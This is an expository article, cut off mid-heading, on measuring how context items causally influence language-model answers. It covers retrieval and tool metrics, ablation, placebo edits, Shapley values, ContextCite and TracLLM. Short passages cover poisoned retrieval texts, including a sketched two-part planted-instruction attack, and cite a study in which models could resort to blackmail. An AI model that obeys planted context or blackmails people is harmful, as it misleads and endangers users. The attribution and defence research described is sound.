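# Component scores and causal influence in evaluating how context changes AI behavior

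## Component scores and causal influence

A large language model answers partly from knowledge in the weights, which it learned in training and can state unaided, and partly from its context, the text it receives when it answers. The user's question is often a small part of that text. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, makes this point about Claude models. The rest can include search results, the output of other programs, standing instructions and notes from earlier conversations. Each separable piece, such as a document, tool result, instruction or stored memory, is a context item.

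Developers commonly test such systems part by part, checking whether the search found the right document, whether the model called the right tool, and whether the reply followed its instructions. A component score measures one part on its own. These scores are easy to obtain and help locate faults, but developers also treat them as evidence that the part improves the model's answers. That is a claim about causal influence, which is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters a context item and keeps all else fixed. A high component score can accompany a large influence, no influence, or a harmful one.

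### How context reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for the passages that best match a question and copies them into the model's input. The search program is called the retriever. Some retrievers, such as BM25, rank passages by the words they share with the question. "Dense" retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning.

The model uses a tool, such as a calculator or a booking system, by writing a structured request. The software runs the request and adds the tool's output to the model's input. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Memory consists of notes or excerpts from earlier sessions, which the software stores outside the model and searches much as it searches documents.

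This happens repeatedly in an agent, a system that works through a task in steps and can act through tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, fetches relevant memory, and proposes, checks and executes an action. The result updates the environment and the memory for the next step, so an item that enters the context early can affect what enters later.

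### What the component scores measure

Retrieval scores require a set of questions for which annotators have marked the relevant passages. The retriever returns a ranked list, and the evaluator looks at the first k entries:

Recall@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages

Precision@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ k

If a question has two relevant passages and the top five contain one of them, recall@5 is 0.5 and precision@5 is 0.2. Neither score depends on the order within the top five. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does. It gives each passage a relevance grade, discounts the grade by rank, and divides the total by what the best possible ordering would have earned:

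DCG@k = sum over ranks i = 1 to k of grade(i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ DCG@k of the ideal ordering

A single relevant passage earns 1 at the first rank and 0.5 at the third.

Evaluators also use a looser success criterion that requires only one relevant passage in the top k. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) ran BM25 on the 7,405 questions of HotpotQA, a test set whose questions draw on more than one passage. The top ten results included at least one relevant passage for 6,484 questions (88%), but every relevant passage for only 2,432 (33%). Published recall figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same criterion.

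For tools, Xu gives two simple ratios. Arguments are the values the model fills in, such as a date or a customer number.

Tool selection accuracy = steps with the correct tool ÷ all steps

Argument accuracy = calls with correct arguments ÷ all calls

Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, instead match the model's tool calls against a reference list. Precision is the number of matched calls divided by the number the model made, and recall is the number of matched calls divided by the number in the reference list. They also caution that, for any tool score, a record of the calls does not show that the model used the results.

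Instruction compliance has a lenient and a strict version, both of which appear in *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark for scientific tasks:

Constraint satisfaction = average, over instructions, of the share of constraints met

Instruction satisfaction = instructions with every constraint met ÷ all instructions

A reply that meets three of an instruction's four constraints scores 0.75 if the measure is the share of constraints met, and zero if the measure requires all of them. Many compliance tests check replies with code, which makes them reliable but narrow. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that such tests can check only what is visible in the output text. They can verify a length limit, but not whether a model followed an instruction to read each file individually, because that leaves no trace in the reply. Compliance also doesn't establish that the instruction had any effect. A model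 that would have written 300 words anyway complies with a 400-word limit, even though the limit didn't change its reply.

Memory scores borrow from retrieval. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses these two:

Gold memory recall = useful memories selected ÷ all useful memories

Useful memory precision = useful memories selected ÷ all memories selected

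Groundedness, which many authors call faithfulness, compares the answer with the context:

Groundedness = claims in the answer that the context supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A second language model usually judges the claims one at a time, as in *AgentMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating RAG systems, pairs groundedness with measures of the retrieved text so that a developer can tell a failed search from a failed answer. Databricks' *Introduction to evaluation & monitoring RAG applications* classes groundedness as a compound metric because it requires both the retriever's output and the model's answer. The guide uses "overall metric" only for measures such as answer correctness.

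Groundedness comes closest of these scores to measuring influence, but it measures whether an answer agrees with a source, not whether the answer depends on it. If a model states the boiling point of water and the retrieved page gives the same figure, the claim is fully grounded, even if the model would state the same figure without the page. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) is based on this distinction between agreement and dependence. The distinction matters because an answer corroborates a source only if the model reached it independently of that source.

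### Defining causal influence

Let y be a possible decision or answer and c a context item. With the question and the rest of the context fixed,

Influence of c on y = P(y with c) − P(y without c)

If a model recommends selling a share with probability 0.40 with a certain paragraph in its input and 0.25 without it, the paragraph's influence on "sell" is +0.15. A negative value means that an item in the context made the decision less likely. Measuring influence requires counterfactual ablation, which means running the model again with the item removed or replaced. An answer flip occurs when changing the context changes the model's answer.

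Researchers measure this quantity in different ways. Zhou and colleagues sample four answers without the item. They count the item as influential if the model gave the item's answer with the item present and in at most one of the four runs without it. If three or four of those runs give the same answer, they count the item as not influential, and if two do, they leave the case unscored. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the original answer fixed and measures how much the log probability of its words drops when a document is removed. This method detects shifts too small to change the answer.

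"Without" has at least two reasonable meanings. Deleting the item shows what the model would have done if the item had never arrived, but it also shortens the input and moves everything after it. A researcher who wants the effect of the item's content alone can instead replace it with neutral text of the same length, though neutral text has effects too. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) averages the decision over five neutral replacements because any single one shifts the model's output in its own way.

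The choice of baseline can substantially change the measured influence. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 59.1% with no added text and 57.5% with neutral text padding the input to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It scored 53.9% when the same padding was hidden from it but kept its place in the sequence, and 36.0% with blank space. Any of these four conditions could serve as the baseline with no added information, so an influence figure means little unless its author states which one was used.

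Liu and Liu also show that a component score can be high even when causal influence is too small to detect. They wrote a risk disclosure for each of twelve US companies, such as a loan condition the company was close to breaching, and inserted it into material from the company's annual report. In a 2,000-token document, the disclosure raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. When they lengthened the document to 128,000 tokens with unrelated accounting and legal prose, they could no longer distinguish the disclosure's effect from that of an irrelevant paragraph. Yet the model retrieved the disclosure for all twelve companies when they asked directly what the filing said about the risk, so it would have received a perfect score on a retrieval test.

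### An invented example with two retrievers

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 100 questions, each of which has one relevant document. It gets 60 right without seeing any documents. A developer then tries two retrievers. A repair is a question the model gets wrong without documents and right with them, and a spoiled answer is the reverse.

| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
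| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Right answers unaided | 60 | 60 |
| Repaired | 25 | 22 |
| Spoiled | 7 | 2 |
| Right answers with retrieval | 78 | 80 |

Retriever A finds more of the right documents than B and corrects more answers, but it also makes more correct answers wrong, and B ends two points ahead. Recall scores could not have shown this. At least 50 of the 90 documents that A found belong to questions the model already answered correctly, so they had no wrong answer to correct. Recall also leaves out the other passages retrieved, including distractors, which are on the right subject but lack the answer and can mislead the model.

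The arithmetic holds generally. Let a be the unaided accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that retrieval repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils:

Accuracy with retrieval = a + (1 − a)r − ah

For A, r is 25/40 and h is 7/60; for B, they are 22/40 and 2/60. If the developer switched to a stronger model that answers 90 questions unaided, and the two rates stayed the same, retriever A would lower the score from 90 to about 86, while B would raise it to between 92 and 93. Their recall would still be 90% and 80%, respectively. The more questions a model can answer from its weights, the more answers a retriever can spoil and the fewer it can repair.

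In real systems, too, context can both repair and corrupt answers. *Return or Revise?* (2026) examines systems that draft an answer and then revise it using retrieved passages. With a standard dense retriever, revision repaired 9.32% of drafts and corrupted 3.05%. Using another model to rerank the passages increased repairs but corrupted about as many drafts as before, so better retrieval can help more without harming less. Revision still produced a net gain of 6 to 10 points in every setup, so these data do not reproduce the reversal in the invented example. Corruption rates can also be much higher than 3%. When *Not One Belief* (2026) gave four models a retrieved sentence that lacked the answer, on questions they had been answering correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 78% in two models, 65% in another and 30% in the last.

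### Two meanings of "does the score predict?"

Someone using recall to choose between systems needs to know whether systems with higher average recall also have higher average answer quality. Evidence about this does not establish which document produced a particular answer.

Statisticians who study evaluation already make part of this distinction. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes the two usual ways to compare an automatic score with human judgment. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over all questions and then correlates the averages. Sample-level correlation compares the systems' outputs on each question separately and then averages those correlations. Errors on individual questions can cancel out in system-level correlation. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a question-answering dataset, a language-model judge's scores on text questions correlated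 with human judgment at above 0.95 across systems under most conditions, but at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across individual answers. The judge scored finished answers, whereas a retrieval score measures an earlier step in producing them.

Evidence is mixed on whether higher average retrieval scores predict better average output quality. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) finds that scores based on how many of the needed facts the retrieved passages contain reliably predict output quality, though less strongly in complex pipelines. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports that better retriever scores on AI policy questions did not consistently come with better answers.

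Irankhah and Arif provide a more direct check for single answers. They replaced BM25 with each of three newer retrievers, all of which found relevant passages for more questions overall. On HotpotQA, however, each replacement missed the relevant passages for between 125 and 156 questions where BM25 had found them. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model both sets of passages for those questions. Only 15% to 21% of its answers went from right to wrong, mostly because the model had already answered wrongly with BM25's passages. In comparison samples where both retrievers had found a relevant passage, 1% to 7% of answers still went from right to wrong. Losing the relevant passages therefore usually didn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and some correct answers became wrong without any drop in the retrieval score. The check covers one model and one dataset, so the exact percentages should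 not be assumed to hold elsewhere.

Even a perfect sample-level correlation between retrieval quality and answer quality would show only that answers are better where retrieval is better. If the context held ten passages, the correlation would not establish that any of them changed the answer, or identify which one did.

### Influence without a change in correctness

Zhou and colleagues explicitly define influence by whether information changed the answer, not by whether the answer is correct. In the invented example, 15 questions remain wrong under retriever A. For each of these, the model may have given the same wrong answer with and without the documents, or two different wrong answers. The number of answer flips could therefore be anywhere from 32 to 47, while accuracy moved by 18 points.

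Many decisions also have no single correct answer. A model choosing between two equally suitable suppliers may switch from one to the other because a brochure was among the retrieved documents. Accuracy would not capture this change. An evaluator's findings therefore depend on the choice of y. If y is "the answer is correct", the average influence of retrieval over the 100 questions is the change in accuracy, +0.18 for A and +0.20 for B. If y is "the model recommends the supplier in the brochure", the same formula measures the brochure's effect on the decision, regardless of which supplier is better.

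## Measuring influence by removing or changing context

A model's output can change in a counterfactual ablation for reasons other than the item the researcher removed or altered. The model might have given a different answer on a second run anyway, or it might have reacted to the input being shorter. Most of the work in a careful ablation is ruling out these explanations.

### The steps of an ablation

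In an invented example, a bank uses a model to recommend whether to accept or reject loan applications. One file contains a note in which a branch employee calls the applicant evasive, and a researcher wants to know how much the note influences the recommendation. The note is the context item, and the outcome is "reject".

The researcher then chooses an edit. There are four common ones:

| Edit | Change to the note | What it tests |
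|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete it | Whether the decision would differ if the note had never arrived |
| Replace | Put other text of similar length in its place | Whether the note's content matters, or only the presence of some note |
| Contradict | Change "evasive" to "forthcoming" | Whether the model follows what the note says |
| Duplicate | Include it twice | Whether repetition adds weight |

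Everything except the note stays the same, including the model version, the instructions, the order of the other documents and the sampling settings. In a conversation or an agent run, the note also influences what the model writes after reading it, so the researcher has to decide whether to keep that text or have the model write it again.

Finally, the researcher runs the model many times in each context and can then compare, across contexts, individual answers, the rates at which the model makes each decision, or the probabilities that it assigns to its original answer.

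The result applies only to the surroundings that the researcher held fixed. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of the "contradict" edit can depend on the model's instructions and on where the edit appears. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then changed one statement in a relevant passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. On trivia questions with the altered statement near the start of the passage, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer 7.9% of the time when its instructions let it rely on its own knowledge, and 20.4% of the time when they made the documents the primary source of truth. Under the stricter instructions, the average rate across fifteen systems was 37.0% with the altered statement near the end of the passage, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle.

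### Random variation

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that a difference between one output before an edit and one after it could therefore be due to chance. Comparing repeated samples from before and after the edit addresses this problem.

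Suppose the loan model recommends "reject" in 14 of 20 runs with the note and in 6 of 20 without it.

Effect = 14/20 − 6/20 = 0.40

Standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.145

95% interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ 0.40 ± 0.28

The note probably makes rejection more likely, but the effect could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.68. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.05 would take about 650 runs in each condition.

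Even this interval is approximate, because the formula assumes that the error follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 results. With few results, the normal formula's intervals missed the true value too often, while Wilson intervals, which allow for small samples, contained it about as often as intended. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rejection rates by a standard method gives a range of 0.09 to 0.62 for the note's effect.

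Many researchers try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, but its output can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of the batch can slightly change the results of the arithmetic, and so change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

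Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how well effects repeat at temperature zero. They took conversations in which a model had done badly, replaced one of its earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model continue with the same user messages. For 60 conversations, they chose the replacement with the largest effect and ran it twice more. All three runs agreed in only 43 conversations (72%) on whether the replacement made the final result better, worse or no different. Some of the chosen effects were probably large partly by chance, which is likely whenever a researcher tests many items once and reports the most influential.

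Li and colleagues started with conversations that had gone badly, which may go better when rerun even without an edit. To account for this, they reran 40 of the conversations both with and without edits. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than the unedited ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.154. Editing therefore had an effect on average, but comparing the edited versions only with the original bad results would have credited the edits with any improvement that came from rerunning.

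Testing many items also raises the risk of false positives. If a researcher tests 20 irrelevant passages at the usual 5% significance level, an average of one will appear influential. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of edits, but detecting an effect of the same size then requires more runs.

### Placebo edits

Rerunning an unchanged context shows how much outputs vary by chance, but not how much they vary in response to trivial changes. A placebo edit, which makes only a trivial change, measures that variation. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked a nearly identical question about "R.A. Fisher". The estimated probability of "yes" rose from 0.870 to 0.948. They ran each version 168,700 times, so chance can't explain the difference. As the number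 of runs grows, almost any edit will eventually have a statistically significant effect.

Their solution is to compare the edit of interest with a whole set of placebo edits:

Test statistic = smallest gap between the edited rate and any placebo rate

The edit counts as influential only if this gap exceeds a chosen threshold. A larger set of placebos better represents the model's range of harmless variation. But if the researcher estimates each placebo rate from few runs, one estimate may fall near the edited rate by chance and hide a real effect.

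Rauba and colleagues instead compare how similar answers are within one condition with how similar they are across conditions. They then shuffle the answers between conditions many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. In one experiment, they asked a healthcare question and told the model to act in various roles. For GPT-4, the four medical roles gave effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none statistically significant. The "comedian" role gave a statistically significant effect size of 0.32. Someone who assumed that a harmless edit would score zero might think an effect size of 0.20 was substantial.

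In the loan case, the researcher could add a note about office parking, as a placebo, to the file that lacks the employee's note. Suppose this raises rejections from 6 to 9 in 20 runs. The employee's note then produces 5 more rejections in 20 runs than the placebo, an effect of 0.25 with a margin of error of about 0.30. The researcher could no longer be confident that the content of the employee's note made a difference.

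*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) includes a placebo that changes the interpretation of its experiment. A small model solved 27.7% of competition mathematics problems when it saw no proposed solutions, but 15.5% when it saw four wrong ones. Substituting solutions to unrelated problems, matched for length, also lowered accuracy, to 16 points below the score without proposals. The model did 4.5 points better with the on-topic wrong solutions than with these placebos, with an interval of −1.8 to 11.8. The experiment therefore doesn't show that wrong solutions mislead the model because they concern the problem at hand. The placebo wasn't inert either, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers the model gave with it matched an answer in the unrelated solutions.

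Researchers can also check beforehand whether their placebos affect the results. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared 30 runs with supposedly neutral additions to statistics questions against 30 runs without them. Across 26 models, the differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero. This rules out a consistent bias, but a particular addition could still help on one question and hurt on another.

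### Length, position and unnatural edits

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which studies how worked examples in a prompt shift a model's internal representations, argues that a control with random text of the same length should be standard. A longer prompt shifts these representations regardless of its content, so a study without this control can find a relationship that is spurious or even the reverse of the true one. The control requires one extra pass through the model per example.

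Some edits keep length and position fixed but produce an input unlike anything in the model's training. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on finding a number in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99%. When Liu hid the filler from the model but left the position numbering unchanged, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Hiding the filler did far more damage than the filler itself, although hiding appears to remove only content.

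Unnatural edits can also understate influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits to the reasoning that models write before acting, in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Inserting sentences written by hand or by another model barely changed how often the model did so. Letting the model generate an alternative sentence at the same point had larger effects. The inserted sentences often fit the surrounding reasoning poorly, and the model ignored them or quickly wrote something that overrode them. Although these edits were to reasoning, a crude replacement passage in a document could fail in the same way.

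### CUE-R

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, applied three of the four edits to retrieved passages. For each question, BM25 supplied five passages, and the model returned an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the passages it had used. Jain and Vedam then removed one passage, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or duplicated it, and reran the model at temperature zero. They used HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar test set. The share of correct answers was:

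| Test set and model | Original | Remove | Replace | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B (100 questions) | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 (100 questions) | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

Removing one passage lowered scores by 15 to 30 points. Replacing it lowered them by about as much, so the shorter input alone does not explain the drop. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B scored 58% with all five passages and 22% with none, so a single passage accounted for most of the benefit of retrieval. Removing one passage lowered GPT-5.2's HotpotQA score less than Qwen-3 8B's, but the 95% intervals (12 to 31 points and 22.5 to 37.5 points) overlap.

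A randomly chosen retrieved passage would probably have had much less influence than these figures show, because Jain and Vedam edited, where possible, a passage that the model had listed as used and that annotators had marked as supporting the answer.

Besides correctness, they measured word overlap with the reference answer, the gap between the model's confidence and its actual correctness, and a grounding score. That score is the share of listed passages whose titles match the annotated supporting passages. They also calculated a "trace divergence" between the original and edited runs:

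Divergence = 0.5 × D + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × C

D = 1 − (passages listed in both runs ÷ passages listed in either run)

A is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise, and C is the change in confidence. For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, mean divergence was 0.63 after removal, 0.64 after replacement and 0.07 after duplication.

Part of the divergence after removal is automatic, because a model cannot list a passage that is no longer there. If it originally listed only the removed passage, D must be 1, and the divergence is at least 0.5 even if the answer and confidence stay the same. If it listed the removed passage and one other, the minimum divergence is 0.25. Replacement has the same effect, but duplication leaves the original passage available. The contrast between 0.63 and 0.07 therefore exaggerates how differently the model behaved.

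In one published example, a model was asked for a birth year, and its answer changed from 1970 to 1968 after a replacement. The divergence was 0.88, of which 0.5 came from the listed passages, 0.3 from the changed answer and 0.08 from a rise in confidence. Jain and Vedam present this as a change that answer-only evaluation would miss. A correctness score would miss it because both answers were wrong, but comparing the two answers directly would catch it.

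Jain and Vedam acknowledge that duplication is the better test of whether divergence adds anything to correctness, since duplication left correctness unchanged at 58.5%. Divergence after duplication was significantly above zero, but divergence cannot be negative, so any variation between runs pushes its average above zero. The original condition's score of zero can't serve as a baseline because it comes from comparing a run with itself. Jain and Vedam report neither reruns of the unedited prompt nor a placebo edit, so it is unknown how much of the 0.07 divergence is due to duplication. The correctness results are much stronger evidence because variation between runs is unlikely to produce consistent losses of 15 to 30 points.

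### Scoring a fixed answer

Generating many new answers is slow. The probe in *The Laws of Context Allocation* avoids this by scoring the model's original answer instead:

Drop for document d = [log P(answer with all documents) − log P(answer without d)] ÷ number of tokens in the answer

Suppose a ten-token answer has a log probability of −2 with all the documents and −7 without one of them. Removing that document lowers the probability of the whole answer from about 14% to 0.1%, and lowers the log probability by an average of 0.5 per token. Since the answer already exists, the model can evaluate all its tokens in one pass. Measuring the influence of each of k documents takes k + 1 passes, one with the full context and one with each document removed, and these can run in parallel.

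To check the probe, *The Laws of Context Allocation* built contexts with exactly two documents that supported different correct answers and padded them with others. A score of 1 means that a method always ranked the supporting documents above the padding, and 0.5 is chance. When the padding came from unrelated searches, BM25 scored close to 1 in contexts of 24 documents, and the probe scored 0.83. When the padding consisted of distractors on the same question, BM25 could no longer separate the documents by topic, and its score fell to 0.44 in contexts of three documents. The probe scored 0.88 in those contexts and 0.82 with 24 documents.

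Another limitation of the probe is that it needs the model's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. These probabilities can also change with hardware and batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied considerably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

A more basic limitation is that the probe measures support for one piece of text, so it can't show what the model would have written without the document. A document can make an answer much more probable even if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Averaging over tokens also dilutes local effects. If a document supplies one name in a 200-token answer, the drop for that name is averaged over all 200 tokens.

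The method then sets negative drops to zero, so the result doesn't show which documents made the answer less likely. It converts the remaining drops into shares that add up to 100%, even if those drops are tiny because the model answered almost entirely from its weights.

The length of the answer can also distort the measurement. With more documents, models tend to write longer and more cautious answers, which shrinks the drop per token. When the models wrote freely, up to 37% of distractors crossed the threshold to count as contributing. When the text was held constant across contexts, the error rate returned to about its intended level. Some of the 37% may not have been errors, because a distractor can influence how a model words an answer without containing the answer.

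### Several contexts for each question

Testing the same question in several contexts can help explain a failure, whereas a single ablation gives only one difference. A 2026 master's thesis in computer science runs each query under five controlled context conditions and separately checks whether the search found the annotated source passage. It uses the combined results to assign the query one of ten behavior labels. The labels distinguish, for example, between systems that relied on retrieval, answered from their weights, followed a passage that was close but wrong, or had the right passage and did not use it. The thesis applies the method to three subject areas and two classes of model capability, and finds distinctions that correctness and groundedness scores do not show.

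Labels like these are more useful to a developer than an average effect, because a missing passage and an ignored one need different fixes. But random variation can make the labels wrong. If each of five conditions had a 10% chance of giving an unusual result on a single run, 41% of queries would have at least one unusual result and could therefore be mislabeled.

### Redundant evidence

Removing one item at a time can miss influence. If two documents contain the same fact, the model can answer from either, and deleting one changes nothing. Jain and Vedam looked for such cases among 51 HotpotQA questions for which BM25 had found at least two supporting passages. They removed each passage separately and then both together. For 7 questions, removing either passage alone did not harm the answer, but removing both did.

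Their averages make the effect look much more widespread than it is. Word overlap with the reference answer fell by 0.205 when they removed the first passage, 0.186 when they removed the second, and 0.493 when they removed both. But the important passage differs from question to question, so each single-removal average includes many cases in which the other passage mattered. On average, removing both lowered overlap by only 0.046 more than the more damaging single removal for each question. For most of these questions, removing one passage at a time was therefore enough to identify the passage that the answer depended on. For the rest, a researcher has to remove items in combination, as methods based on Shapley values do by averaging an item's effect over many subsets of the context.

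## Estimating the influence of each passage

Removing passages one at a time misses redundant evidence, but testing every combination is impractical because fifty passages have more than a quadrillion. Attribution methods instead test a small selection of combinations and use the results to score each passage's contribution to the output. For each combination, most methods score the original answer rather than generate a new one.

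### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out scores each passage by how much the answer's probability, or log probability, drops when only that passage is removed. It takes n + 1 runs of the model for n passages.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one by one, and noting how much each raises the probability of the answer when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders of arrival:

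Shapley value of i = sum over sets S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in S, and s is the number of passages in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those passages come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to divide credit among cooperating language models, lists four conditions that no other formula meets in full. Applied to passages, the conditions are that the shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable passages get equal shares, a passage that never changes v gets nothing, and adding two functions v adds each passage's shares.

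Two invented cases show how the methods differ. Each has two passages, A and B, and the table gives the probability of the answer in each context.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Joint pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. Two texts that each give the release date of a television series form a redundant pair. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" form a joint pair if the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller.

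For the redundant pair, each passage scores:

Leave-one-out = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

Shapley = ½(0.9 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4

For the joint pair:

Leave-one-out = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

Shapley = ½(0.1 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

Leave-one-out gives each redundant passage a score of zero, although together the passages raised the probability by 0.8. In the joint case, its scores add up to 1.6, twice the actual effect. The Shapley values add up to 0.8 in both cases, but they are identical, so they don't show whether deleting one passage would prevent the answer, as in the joint case, or have no effect, as in the redundant case.

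A further quantity does separate them:

Interaction = v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction is −0.8 for the redundant pair and +0.8 for the joint pair. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) applies a related measure to pairs of search programs, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means redundancy. Fifty passages form 1,225 pairs, so measuring every pair's interaction would take more than a thousand runs.

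Exact Shapley values require even more runs: 1,024 for ten passages and over a million for twenty. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders, which takes about n runs per order for n passages. Assuming that documents act independently also saves runs, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls this unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

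*MaxShapley* (2025) makes exact Shapley values practical to compute by changing how a set of sources is valued. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is the sum, over the key points, of the highest support score in the set. This handles overlapping sources well, but each source's share measures judged support, so a source can receive a share without having changed the answer.

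### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed an alternative that many later methods build on or compare themselves with. It treats each sentence as a separate item, removes a random half of the sentences on average, and records the probability of the original answer. After repeating this, usually 32 times or more, it fits a linear equation to the results:

Predicted log-odds of the answer = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

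The log-odds of a probability p are log[p ÷ (1 − p)], and xᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. LASSO, the fitting procedure, sets weak weights to zero. The number of runs needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences.

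A linear equation can't represent either of the invented cases. When fitted to all four contexts without the LASSO penalty, it gives every passage a weight of 2.2, so, like Shapley values, it can't distinguish the two cases. It also predicts that removing one passage of the redundant pair lowers the probability of the answer from 96% to 75%, when the probability actually stays at 90%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the equation against a few ablations not used to fit it. But the ablations that would reveal a failure may be rare. If five sentences state the same fact, a random ablation removes all five only once in 32 tries.

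Two other problems arise because sentences depend on one another. Suppose a sentence about John is followed by "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco". Deleting the sentence about Charlie's home makes "he" refer to John. The second problem occurs within the answer. If it says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may appear independent of the context, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence. But the context still influenced the second sentence indirectly, through the first.

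### Cheaper searches

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out but reduce the computation it needs in three ways. They reuse the model's stored calculations for the text before the removed passage, which saves about half the computation. They remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. They also use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that it takes less time than generating the answer.

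The target is still the leave-one-out score, so redundant passages score about zero. If both copies are in the same paragraph, removing that paragraph reveals their influence, but the next test removes one sentence at a time and misses it.

TracLLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches only for the K most influential passages. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the best K, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. With 200 passages, K = 5 and five sampled orders, this takes roughly 300 runs, compared with 1,000 for ordinary sampled Shapley values. Wang and colleagues prove that, with Shapley values as the group scores, the search finds every responsible passage in the joint case, where the answer appears only if all of them are present, and in the redundant case, where any one of them is enough. The proof covers any number of responsible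 passages up to K.

TracLLM also averages only about the largest fifth of a passage's increases, because a passage that depends on another adds little until the other is included. This makes responsible passages stand out, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. In both invented cases, each passage would score 0.8.

To test the methods on redundant evidence, Wang and colleagues planted five false texts per question in three large collections. Any one of the five could generally produce the wrong answer on its own. Llama-3.1-8B read 50 retrieved texts, and each method had to identify the ones that caused its wrong answer. Precision is the share of identified texts that were false.

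| Method | Precision on the three collections | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.71–0.82 | 108–152 |
| ContextCite | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
| Each text alone | 0.75–0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one false text left others in place. The reverse test, "each text alone", measures how probable the answer is when a single text is the entire context. It came within a few points of TracLLM in about a fiftieth of the time. But the experiment favours this test because each planted text was sufficient by itself. An attacker could instead plant one text that gives Bob's favourite phrase and another that tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither would do much alone, so the test would probably miss both.

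### Learning from attention

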